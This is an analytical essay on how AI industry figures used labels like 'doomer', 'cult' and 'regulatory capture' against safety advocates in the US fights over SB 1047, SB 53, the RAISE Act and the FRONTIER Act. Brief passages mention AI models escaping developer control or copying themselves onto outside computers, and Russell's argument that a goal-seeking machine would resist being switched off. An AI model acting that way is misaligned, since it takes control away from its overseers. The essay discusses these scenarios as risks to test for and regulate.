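# How AI company leaders labelled safety advocates and safety-minded rivals in US legislative fights, 2023–2026

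## The bills, the speakers and the difference between attacking a person and answering a claim

Since 2023, lawmakers in California, New York and the US Congress have proposed laws on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Some researchers and AI companies want such laws because they think advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Other researchers, companies and investors think the laws are premature, unworkable or self-serving. The two camps have argued about the bills and about each other in hearings, essays and podcasts. Chief executives, chief scientists and investors have called supporters of the bills cultists, fear-mongers and "doomers" (a mostly hostile name for people who think advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity, often extended to anyone who backs safety rules). They have also accused some supporters of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules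 that serve the regulated firms, or one of them, instead of the public.

Words like these are delegitimizing labels, which give listeners a reason to disregard a speaker rather than a reason to doubt the speaker's claims. Some of the people who used these labels also made detailed arguments about the bills, and some did not, so each case needs to be considered separately.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, defines the harm in dispute fairly exactly. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, "catastrophic risk" covers a single incident with 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, to which an AI model materially contributed. The model must have given help, not otherwise publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carried out something like a cyberattack or a killing without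 meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. People disagree about how likely such incidents are and whether a given law would make them less likely. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a safety bill in 2024, writing that its focus on the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller models might turn out equally dangerous, The Hill reported. Right or wrong, this objection is about the bill's design and not the character of its supporters.

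The seven fights below are the ones in which the labels mostly appeared.

| Fight | Who introduced it | What it would do | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing debate, 2023 | Sam Altman proposed it to a Senate subcommittee; Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later put it in a framework | Make developers of the most powerful models obtain a federal licence | Congress passed no licensing law |
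| SB 1047, California, 2024 | State Senator Scott Wiener | Require safety testing of models that cost more than $100 million to train | Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| State-law moratorium, 2025 | House Republicans, then Senator Ted Cruz in the Senate | Stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years | The Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Wiener | Make developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
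| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes | Impose similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | President Donald Trump | Set federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | In effect, though Congress has not put its aims into a statute |
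| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Create federal duties for frontier developers and bar new state duties on the same subjects | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |

### What the bills have in common

The two state laws that survived, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require less than the vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical incidents. SB 53 also extends protection for whistleblowers. New York's law is similar, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to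 the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Paypers also notes that a third law, Illinois's SB 315, adds independent audits from 2027. Neither the California nor the New York law requires a company to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

The FRONTIER Act goes further. As introduced, it would require the largest developers to pay a licensed outside body to continually judge whether their precautions are adequate. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a provisional finding and 90 days on a final one, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Critics who call the federal bill a power to switch off AI models can therefore cite some of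 its text, but nothing in the text of SB 53 supports the same claim.

All these measures target *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so legislators use a *compute threshold*, the amount of training computation above which a law applies. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all set it at 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications). The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. In New York, the total also includes computation the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other modifications.

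A test based on compute alone would treat a university with one very large training run like a giant company, so the bills add a financial test for the heavier duties. California and New York both set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending. Under that bill, a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months, and a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending. A laboratory with $100 million in sales and $2 billion in development costs would therefore carry the heavier duties under the federal bill but not under the California or New York thresholds. Readers need to know which firms fall above each threshold to judge two opposite accusations that recur in these fights, that the laws crush start-ups and that they protect incumbents.

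*Open-weight models* raise a separate problem. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can run or change the models. A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published, and it is hard to say how responsible the developer should be when a stranger modifies a copy and does harm with it. Companies that publish weights, and the many start-ups that build on them, have checked every bill for an answer to that question.

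The last term is *preemption*, federal law overriding state law. Full preemption removes state rules whether they are weaker or stronger than the federal one, while *floor preemption* lets stricter state laws stand. Supporters argue, as Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute did in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time. Opponents argue that Congress might replace strong state protections with weak federal ones, or with none. The 2025 moratorium would have replaced them with none for ten years.

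Trump's executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied within days that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The order has still put pressure on states. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced it with a milder law in May 2026 before any court had ruled.

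Preemption is also the unsettled part of the FRONTIER Act. The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as its targets. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary with floor preemption instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. If the act has not passed when the old Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

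### The speakers and what they stand to gain or lose

Most of the people who appear in the following sections had money or a career riding on the outcome, whichever side they took.

Three of them invest in young companies. Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which holds stakes in many AI start-ups, including the French open-weight developer Mistral. Garry Tan has been president and chief executive of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator since January 2023. Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, runs the investment firm AI Fund and the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and joined Amazon's board in 2024. Start-ups gain when they can build cheaply on other people's models, so a rule that made models costlier to develop or riskier to publish would hurt these investors even if it never applied directly to their companies.

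Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was chief AI scientist at Meta through the fights of 2023 to 2025, while Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models. He left at the end of 2025 to found a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence. He has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. That view supports his scepticism about the bills and, since 2025, has also been the premise of his business. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models, and has run it throughout, apart from a short break in 2026. Lau and colleagues report that he resigned on 12 November and that the board reinstated him 11 days later.

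David Sacks, who co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures, became Trump's AI and crypto "czar" in January 2025. He gave up that post in March 2026 to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. His remarks from the White House had an official weight that they would not have had on a podcast in 2023.

The other three run, or help to run, the companies that the laws would regulate. Sam Altman has been chief executive of OpenAI since 2019, except for a few days in November 2023 when its board removed him. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark worked at OpenAI before they co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei is its chief executive, and Clark led its policy work until March 2026, when he became its head of public benefit. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded laboratory, and it sells frontier models in competition with OpenAI, Google and others. A safety law would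 cost it money, but its critics focused on the possibility that the law would also cost its competitors more or make its reputation worth more.

Many safety groups outside the companies get money from donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Opponents of these groups have also used the movement's name as a label.

### Kinds of personal attack

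An *ad hominem* argument tries to get listeners to reject a claim by attacking the person who makes it. In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), the usual reference, the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton argued that such attacks are sometimes reasonable, though textbooks once listed them simply as fallacies. To tell which are reasonable, he proposed sorting them into types and asking what each type would have to show.

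The *abusive* type dismisses an argument by attacking the speaker's character, for example by calling them a crank, a liar or a fanatic. "Cultist" belongs here, and "doomer" usually does too. "Cultist" entered the AI debate in 2023, as did "bootleggers", a term for people who profit from a rule that others support on principle.

Walton's *circumstantial* type charges the speaker with an inconsistency between words and conduct. His usual example is a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child may fairly wonder how seriously the parent takes the warning, but the evidence that smoking causes cancer is unchanged. Critics often make a similar charge in AI, that someone says the technology could kill everyone and yet builds it, and they have made it against both Amodei and Altman. It is fair to ask either man about this, but the charge has no bearing on whether a particular model could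 help someone make a pathogen.

The *bias* ad hominem is the claim that the speaker has something to gain and so is not weighing the evidence honestly. Many textbooks treat it as part of the circumstantial type, but the two are worth separating. The charge of regulatory capture is a bias ad hominem. Walton judges such charges partly by the kind of conversation in which they come up. Nobody faults a defence lawyer for arguing one side, but a scientist who advises a committee is supposed to look at both, so a hidden stake there is a real defect.

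*Poisoning the well* is the extreme case, in which the attack discredits in advance anything the person could say. The phrase goes back to John Henry Newman, the English convert to Catholicism, who used it in 1864 against Charles Kingsley. Kingsley had written that Catholic clergy did not value truth for its own sake, and Newman saw that readers who accepted this would take his every denial as another lie. "Cult" can work the same way. People who accept the label can dismiss a member's evidence as indoctrination and her calm arguments as a sign of training.

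"Fear-mongering" is harder to classify because it accuses someone of deliberately exaggerating a danger, which is a claim about both their motive and the size of the danger. The claim about the danger can be checked, and anyone who uses the word should give listeners some evidence that the danger is smaller than the person says.

### When a motive matters

Evidence about a speaker's motives is relevant when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Courts let lawyers cross-examine a witness about money because jurors were not there and have to rely on the witness's account. The AI fights include plenty of such testimony. When a laboratory reports that an unreleased model did or did not do something alarming in an internal test, legislators usually cannot run the test themselves, so it is sensible for them to ask what the laboratory gains from being believed.

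Suppose a legislator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a certain model can give real help with a weapon, and a company's chief executive tells her that it can. If he is eight times as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false, she should raise her estimate to about two in three. If she then learns that he would have said it in either case, because the claim impresses investors or hurts a competitor, his statement carries no information and she should return to one in five, but she has no reason to go lower. Even a completely successful charge about someone's motives only removes the support their word had provided. It is not evidence for the opposite conclusion, though people who make such charges often talk as if it were.

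Readers don't need to consider a speaker's motive when they can check the reasons for a claim themselves. Anyone can read a bill and see whether it covers models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the answer is the same whether the claim comes from Andreessen or from a professor with no investments.

Many claims fall between these two. In November 2025 the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that the federal budget would be about $600 billion better off through 2035 if Congress overrode the states' AI laws. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue he expected from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the total depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The association's interest in the result is a good reason to check those assumptions,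 but the quality of the estimate depends on the assumptions themselves.

Forecasts of catastrophe are the most awkward of these in-between claims. No legislator can check a prediction about systems that do not exist yet, so the credibility of the people making it does count. But credibility depends on more than financial interest. Walton's questions for assessing expert testimony cover whether the person is trustworthy, whether they are an expert in the right field, whether other experts agree, and what evidence the opinion rests on. If scientists with no stake in any AI company make the same forecast as a chief executive with a large one, his stake does much less to explain why he makes it.

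### Four questions, tried on a bridge

Each episode in the following sections raises the same four questions.

1. Does the speaker say anything about the bill or the risk, or only about the people on the other side?
2. If there is a claim about the bill or the risk, is it accurate?
3. Did the speaker, or the speaker's company, argue the point elsewhere?
4. If the speaker alleges a motive, is there evidence for it?

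An invented case shows how they work. A state senator proposes a bill requiring operators of road bridges with a main span over 300 metres to hire an independent inspector every two years, publish the findings, and report any cracked cable within 72 hours. A structural engineer who owns an inspection company testifies in favour. She calculates from published data that one common type of cable weakens faster than its designers assumed. She also says that on a private job last year she saw cracks in a bridge she is not free to name. The head of a toll-bridge company opposes the bill and makes three remarks about it over the next month.

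On a podcast he says that the collapse cult has found itself a senator. This is only a label. It makes no claim about bridges, so there is nothing to apply the second question to. Asking the third question does turn up an argument, because his company had sent the committee a twelve-page letter arguing that sensors inside the cables find cracks sooner than a visit every two years. That may well be right. The podcast remark is still not an argument, but it is no reason to skip the letter. A report would need to mention both the letter and the insult to be fair to him and to the engineer.

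On television he says that the fear-mongers are about to close every footbridge in the state. This time he has made a claim, but it is false, because the bill covers only road bridges above a certain length and does not close any of them. Perhaps he was exaggerating for effect, but viewers who have not read the bill cannot know that. To justify the word "fear-mongers", he would have to show that the cables are safer than she says, and he has not mentioned her calculation.

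At the hearing he says that the engineer will make a fortune out of the bill. Her accounts partly support this, because a third of her company's income comes from inspections and the bill would create more of them. The committee should take this into account when it considers the cracks in the unnamed bridge, because it has only her word for them, and it might ask for photographs or send a second inspector. It should ignore her income when it considers the calculation, which any competent engineer can repeat. He also hasn't shown that she supports the bill *because* of the money. It would count against him if she had called for inspections in engineering journals for ten years before she started the company. If the bill had a clause reserving the work for firms with her certificate, that would count in his favour, but his complaint would then be about the text of the bill, and the senator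 could fix it by striking the clause.

The same questions apply to her. Her reply that he would sooner pay for funerals than for inspectors is abuse. He has a stake too, since his company would have to pay for the inspections. His case for sensors also relies on readings that nobody outside the company has seen. Until he publishes them, the committee has only his word for how well the sensors work, and should treat it as it treats her word about the unnamed bridge.

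## 2023: the first calls for AI licensing and the first labels

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to regulate companies like his. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for specifics, Altman said that Congress should create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale, with the power to revoke the licence. He also said that models should have to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether they can copy themselves and escape onto outside computers, and that independent experts should audit the results.

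Several senators liked the idea. Lindsey Graham compared it to nuclear power, where a commission has to license a plant before anyone can build it. The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency.

Altman also told Senator Jon Ossoff that new rules should not hold back small companies, individual researchers or open-source models. He said training compute would be the easiest way to decide which models need a licence, but he preferred a test of capability, such as whether a model could help create a new biological agent. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for systems closer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and not for the models of 2023.

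The other two witnesses' positions differed from what self-interest might predict. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a much older and larger company than OpenAI, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and thought a new agency unnecessary. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and critic of the big AI laboratories, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, and an agency that could recall products.

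Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance. His answer weakens the charge that he wanted rules for personal profit, though a founder can want his company to win for other reasons. In June 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied for lighter regulation in Europe, asking EU officials to keep general-purpose models like its own out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act.

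Two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, also signed, but LeCun did not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also lists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, among the signatories.

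The sentence did not call for a pause or any other policy. An open letter in March had asked laboratories to pause the training of their largest models for six months, and Altman had criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023). The statement's organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that they hoped to bring extinction risk into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise without seeming extreme.

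### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen published a 7,000-word reply on 6 June on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Later that month he told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. In the essay he uses an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle to sort the people asking for regulation into two groups.

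Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations in Washington, and he was puzzled that companies did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally feared losing them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he argued that a rule lasts when it has two kinds of supporter. Baptists back laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, while bootleggers back the same laws because closed bars send them customers. The Baptists supply the public reason, the bootleggers profit, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. The theory explains why rules appear and why they are hard to remove, but it doesn't address whether the Baptists are right about alcohol. Yandle himself considered alcohol a real public concern, and in 1999 he called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

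Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, moved the story to Prohibition in the 1920s and recast it. The Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved AI vendors from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and he cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after which the biggest banks grew bigger. (They had also lobbied against much of that act, which he leaves out.)

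The comparison with bootleggers is a bit loose, because a bootlegger sells outside the law and a licensed AI company would sell inside it. Yandle's article has a closer match in the medieval London weavers, who got a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth to have the dimensions they already used. A safety standard that happened to describe one AI company's existing practice would work the same way. So Andreessen's worry is reasonable, and a legislator can test it by checking whose practices a bill would write into law. In June 2023 Andreessen had no bill to check, only Altman's testimony, and he didn't mention that Altman had asked Congress to spare open-source models and small companies.

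Andreessen then wrote that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a "bootlegger", and he linked to examples at universities and think tanks. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor at Baylor University, objected in his notes on the essay to the Stanford example, a report in which researchers had found many benefits in AI and some causes for concern. Andreessen's rule is also too broad to be useful. His own firm invests in AI companies, as he says at the end of the essay, so readers who applied the rule would have to discount him too.

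### What he said about the risks themselves

Andreessen conceded that it "isn't sufficient" to name the actors and attack their motives. Most of the essay discusses five risks in turn: that AI will kill everyone, damage society through harmful content, destroy jobs, worsen inequality, and help bad people do bad things.

Andreessen calls the idea that AI could cause extinction a category error, because living things evolved to want to survive and AI is only mathematics that people own and control. He says it will no more come alive than a toaster will. The people who signed the statement were mostly worried about something other than AI coming alive. Russell, for one, had argued for years that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. That argument doesn't require the machine to be alive or to feel anything.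 Andreessen's remark that people control AI also assumes they would still control a much more capable system, which is the point in dispute.

He makes a better argument when he asks what observation would prove the fear wrong, and how anyone would know that danger was getting close. Part of an answer already existed. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself, and found it ineffective at this. Three weeks before the essay appeared, Altman had proposed making such tests compulsory. But his objection still has some force, because these tests can't show whether a model able to copy itself would go on to harm anyone, and in 2023 there was no agreed list of results that would count as reassuring.

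Andreessen's chapter on jobs is ordinary economics. He argues that machines lower prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things, and that this spending creates new work. He argues similarly about inequality, saying that owners of a technology get richest by selling it to everybody. Jacobs, who disliked nearly all of the essay, praised this part for addressing the question.

Andreessen does acknowledge the risk that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will misuse AI. He writes that existing laws already forbid the harmful acts, and that governments should use AI for defence, for instance against cyberattacks and biological threats. A supporter of licensing could reply that criminal law mostly works after the harm is done, which is too late to prevent an epidemic. Still, his argument is about policy, and it bears directly on the safety bills that legislators proposed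 later. He adds that the greatest risk is that China gets ahead.

### The comparison with cults

In the chapter on extinction, Andreessen says he will do something he normally would not and question his opponents' motives, though he had already called some of them venal. He suggests that scientists who build AI and warn about it are boasting, that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", and that AI risk "has developed into a cult". To support the cult claim, he notes that California has produced many cults, some of them violent, and says the movement has attracted industry experts and rich donors, one of them Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He also quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is coming, and adds AI terms in square brackets.

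Whether a group is a cult depends mainly on how it treats its members. In the early 1980s, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied political indoctrination in China, proposed three signs: a charismatic leader whom members come to worship, coercive persuasion, and exploitation of members by those at the top. Another sign might be that members lose a lot by leaving. A movement with strong beliefs may show none of these signs, and some cults have quite vague beliefs.

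The signatories of the extinction statement do not fit this description. They included the heads of three competing companies and professors at many universities. They had no common leader and disagreed about what to do, as Altman's criticism of the pause letter showed.

Andreessen does have some evidence about a much smaller group. He links to a 2021 post by Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies the risk that AI poses to humanity. She described secrecy, fear and mental breakdowns among people in and around the institute. Lifton's signs concern facts of this sort, and they deserve an answer from the organisations involved. But Taylor published her account on LessWrong, the movement's main forum, where members argued at length about whether she was right about the causes. A group with real control over its members would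 be unlikely to tolerate that. Her account also concerns a few dozen people in one city, while Andreessen applied the word "cult" to everybody in "AI risk".

The Wikipedia passage that Andreessen annotated in brackets is weaker evidence than he supposes. The believers it describes expect a group of the devout to survive the disaster and live in a purified world, while people who fear extinction from AI expect nobody to survive it. Some of them do also hope for a wonderful future if all goes well, so there is some likeness. But the passage could be applied to Andreessen's essay too. He also expects AI to change everything, promises every child an infinitely loving machine tutor, calls AI development a moral obligation, and closes by calling its engineers heroes. This doesn't show that he belongs to a cult, because most people who expect a new technology to matter a great deal could be described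 the same way.

He adds that the cult explains why these people sound so extreme, and that they have no secret knowledge. His example of an extreme position, air strikes on data centres, comes from a single Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Berkeley institute. Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to enforce an international ban by force. Jacobs, who also does not believe AI will kill everyone, thought it misleading to treat such an unusual critic as typical.

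### LeCun, Ng and the replies

Scientists began to quarrel publicly over the charge of regulatory capture in late October 2023, just before the British government's international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Max Tegmark, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, had thanked two of the politicians involved for taking the risk seriously and wrote that snark and corporate lobbying could not refute the case for it. LeCun replied on 29 October, in a post reproduced by DailyAI, that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research.

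LeCun therefore accused the chief executives of acting from self-interest and the scientists of helping them without meaning to, much as Andreessen had. Tangermann, in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, quotes his argument that AI systems will come to hold most human knowledge and culture, and that people everywhere can contribute to them only if the platforms are open. If regulation killed open-source AI, LeCun wrote, a few companies on the US West Coast and in China would control what everyone reads and sees. He thought engineers could make AI safe by building in objectives and guardrails. He had told the Financial Times that the wish to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence, or Einstein would have been rich and powerful. In the same month he blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among leading companies, according to The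 Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

The three companies had lobbied governments, and together with Microsoft they had founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, as an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) pointed out. Meta lobbied for the opposite outcome. There was less evidence that the three companies wanted to ban open research. Altman had asked Congress to exempt open models below the threshold, and he wrote on X that year that regulatory capture was bad. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and asked officials to study open-weight models, but did not ban or license them. LeCun still had a point about licensing, because a developer that publishes its weights could not comply with a licence that obliged it to monitor or recall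 its most powerful models. Meta was the largest such developer.

Andrew Ng made a similar charge at almost the same time. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source, and that lobbyists were using this fear to argue for harmful laws. He named no companies, so his charge was harder to check than LeCun's. Hinton replied on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which he said did not fit what he called Ng's conspiracy theory. His departure is good evidence of his own motives, since he gave up a job and gained nothing commercially, but it doesn't clear Google or OpenAI of the charge. Ng answered that he was not alleging a conspiracy and did not doubt Hinton's sincerity, but thought the fear was overblown and was leading governments towards licensing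 rules that would crush open source.

In December, Ng also made this argument in his newsletter, where he described telling GPT-4 that it could start a nuclear war and failing to persuade it to do so. This is limited evidence about one 2023 model, and the people he was answering were mostly worried about later models.

Hassabis replied to LeCun on CNBC on 31 October, saying he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He said he was concerned about present harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and, in the longer term, keeping very capable systems under control. He said governments should start discussing the control problem early, not on the eve of something dangerous. His reply answers the accusation that the danger is a pretext, but it doesn't settle whether Google would benefit from a licensing system.

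People who weren't selling AI models shared this suspicion. Palazzolo suggested on the technology news site The Information that Altman and Amodei might have another agenda when they warned of danger (*Beware of Fear-Mongering in AI Regulation; Meta Scores Another Point for Open-Source*). In July 2026, when all three laboratory leaders were again backing regulation, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that critics again feared regulatory capture.

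### "Doomer"

The word "doomer" is older than the argument about AI. In the 2000s, people on internet forums about peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon decline permanently, used it for those who expected industrial society to collapse. Some proudly called themselves doomers and stored food. Around 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the doomer as a gloomy young man with a cigarette, with a name that played on "boomer". Writers on climate change then applied the word to people who thought it was too late to act.

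In all of these uses, a doomer has more or less given up. The word is an odd fit for most of the people who were called doomers in 2023, because they were asking for things they believed would work, such as a licensing agency created by Congress. A few people in AI do come close to the older meaning. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that humanity would probably fail and should aim to "die with dignity".

Andreessen's essay also extends "doomer" from people who fear extinction to those who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and then to anyone who thinks automation will destroy jobs. He links to an article that calls the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who died in 1964, the original AI doomer. A day after the essay came out, "doomers" appeared in a headline (Gordon, 2023, *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*).

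"Pessimist", "safety researcher" and "advocate of regulation" are more exact terms than "doomer". A pessimist expects things to go badly and may think regulation is useless or harmful. A safety researcher studies how AI systems fail and how to prevent it, and may be quite hopeful about the result. An advocate of regulation wants a law, though not necessarily because of extinction risk. At the Senate hearing, Montgomery wanted mandatory impact assessments for high-risk uses because of bias and deception, and Marcus talked mostly about elections and unreliable information. LeCun wanted engineers to build safer systems and opposed the rules. Someone who hears only "doomer" can't tell which of these positions a person holds, or what evidence would count against it.

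### "EA"

Two events that had little to do with AI laws made effective altruism useful to critics. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had been among the movement's best-known donors, his foundation had funded work on AI safety, and FTX had invested about $500 million in Anthropic. Andreessen could make the connection just by naming him. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud on 2 November 2023, a few hours after the Bletchley Park summit closed. The fraud was a fair reason to ask how the movement chose its donors and why its leaders had trusted him.

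Fifteen days later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". The directors gave almost no details, and other people offered explanations. Two of the four who voted to remove him had links to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the movement, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of one of its main charities. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

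Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote in The Information during those days that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the world's path to the benefits of AI. His article applied the older charge of cultishness to effective altruism by name, this time against people who had nearly brought down the world's most valuable AI start-up. Khosla was guessing that the directors' beliefs had driven their vote. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers concluded that the board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

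## 2024: labels used in the fight over California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three organisations co-sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped to write it and campaigned for it. One was the Center for AI Safety, directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, which had published the extinction statement the year before. Another was Encode Justice, a youth group that school students founded in 2020 to fight a ballot measure on algorithms in bail decisions. The third was Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit that wanted a public computing cluster for researchers. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the cluster was added to it as part of a deal. Most of the labels that opponents soon gave the bill's backers fitted the Center for AI Safety much better than the other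 two sponsors.

### "The Doomer's Delusion"

In May the state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and the attacks became more personal. On 26 May Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI start-up, wrote on X that he had listened to Hendrycks for several hours and found him "charming, measured, intelligent and incredibly dangerous". In the post, which Weekly Digest copied, he accused Hendrycks of deliberately lying when he claimed that the bill protected open-source AI. Jeffries also objected to the bill's requirement to build in a shutdown, and later to its vague standards and the certificate that developers would have to sign under penalty of perjury. As evidence of the lie, he cited Hendrycks's estimate of an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. But Hendrycks gave that figure openly, and although it explains why he wanted strict rules, it does not show that he hid anything. Jeffries also treated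 Hendrycks's calm manner as a warning sign. This is a common way of poisoning the well, because it meant that Hendrycks could not improve his standing by being reasonable.

LeCun wrote about the supporters as a group in an eleven-point list, "The Doomer's Delusion". He had posted it by 28 May, when Muffett (2024) copied it onto his blog in *It's nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism*. In the list, doomers start from the belief that AI will probably kill everyone. They conclude that a few companies must have a monopoly, AI systems must have a remote kill switch, the builders of large models must be liable forever for what other people do with them, and governments must ban open-source AI. LeCun writes the remaining points as "we", as if the doomers were confessing. They will pretend to like open source, frighten the public, set up a "one-person institute" and take "insane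 levels of funding" from "clueless billionaires".

LeCun names neither the bill nor any of its supporters. The kill switch and liability he mentions loosely match parts of SB 1047, so he probably had it in mind. Readers can compare those points with the bill's text, but they can't check his reference to a one-person institute because he doesn't say whose it is.

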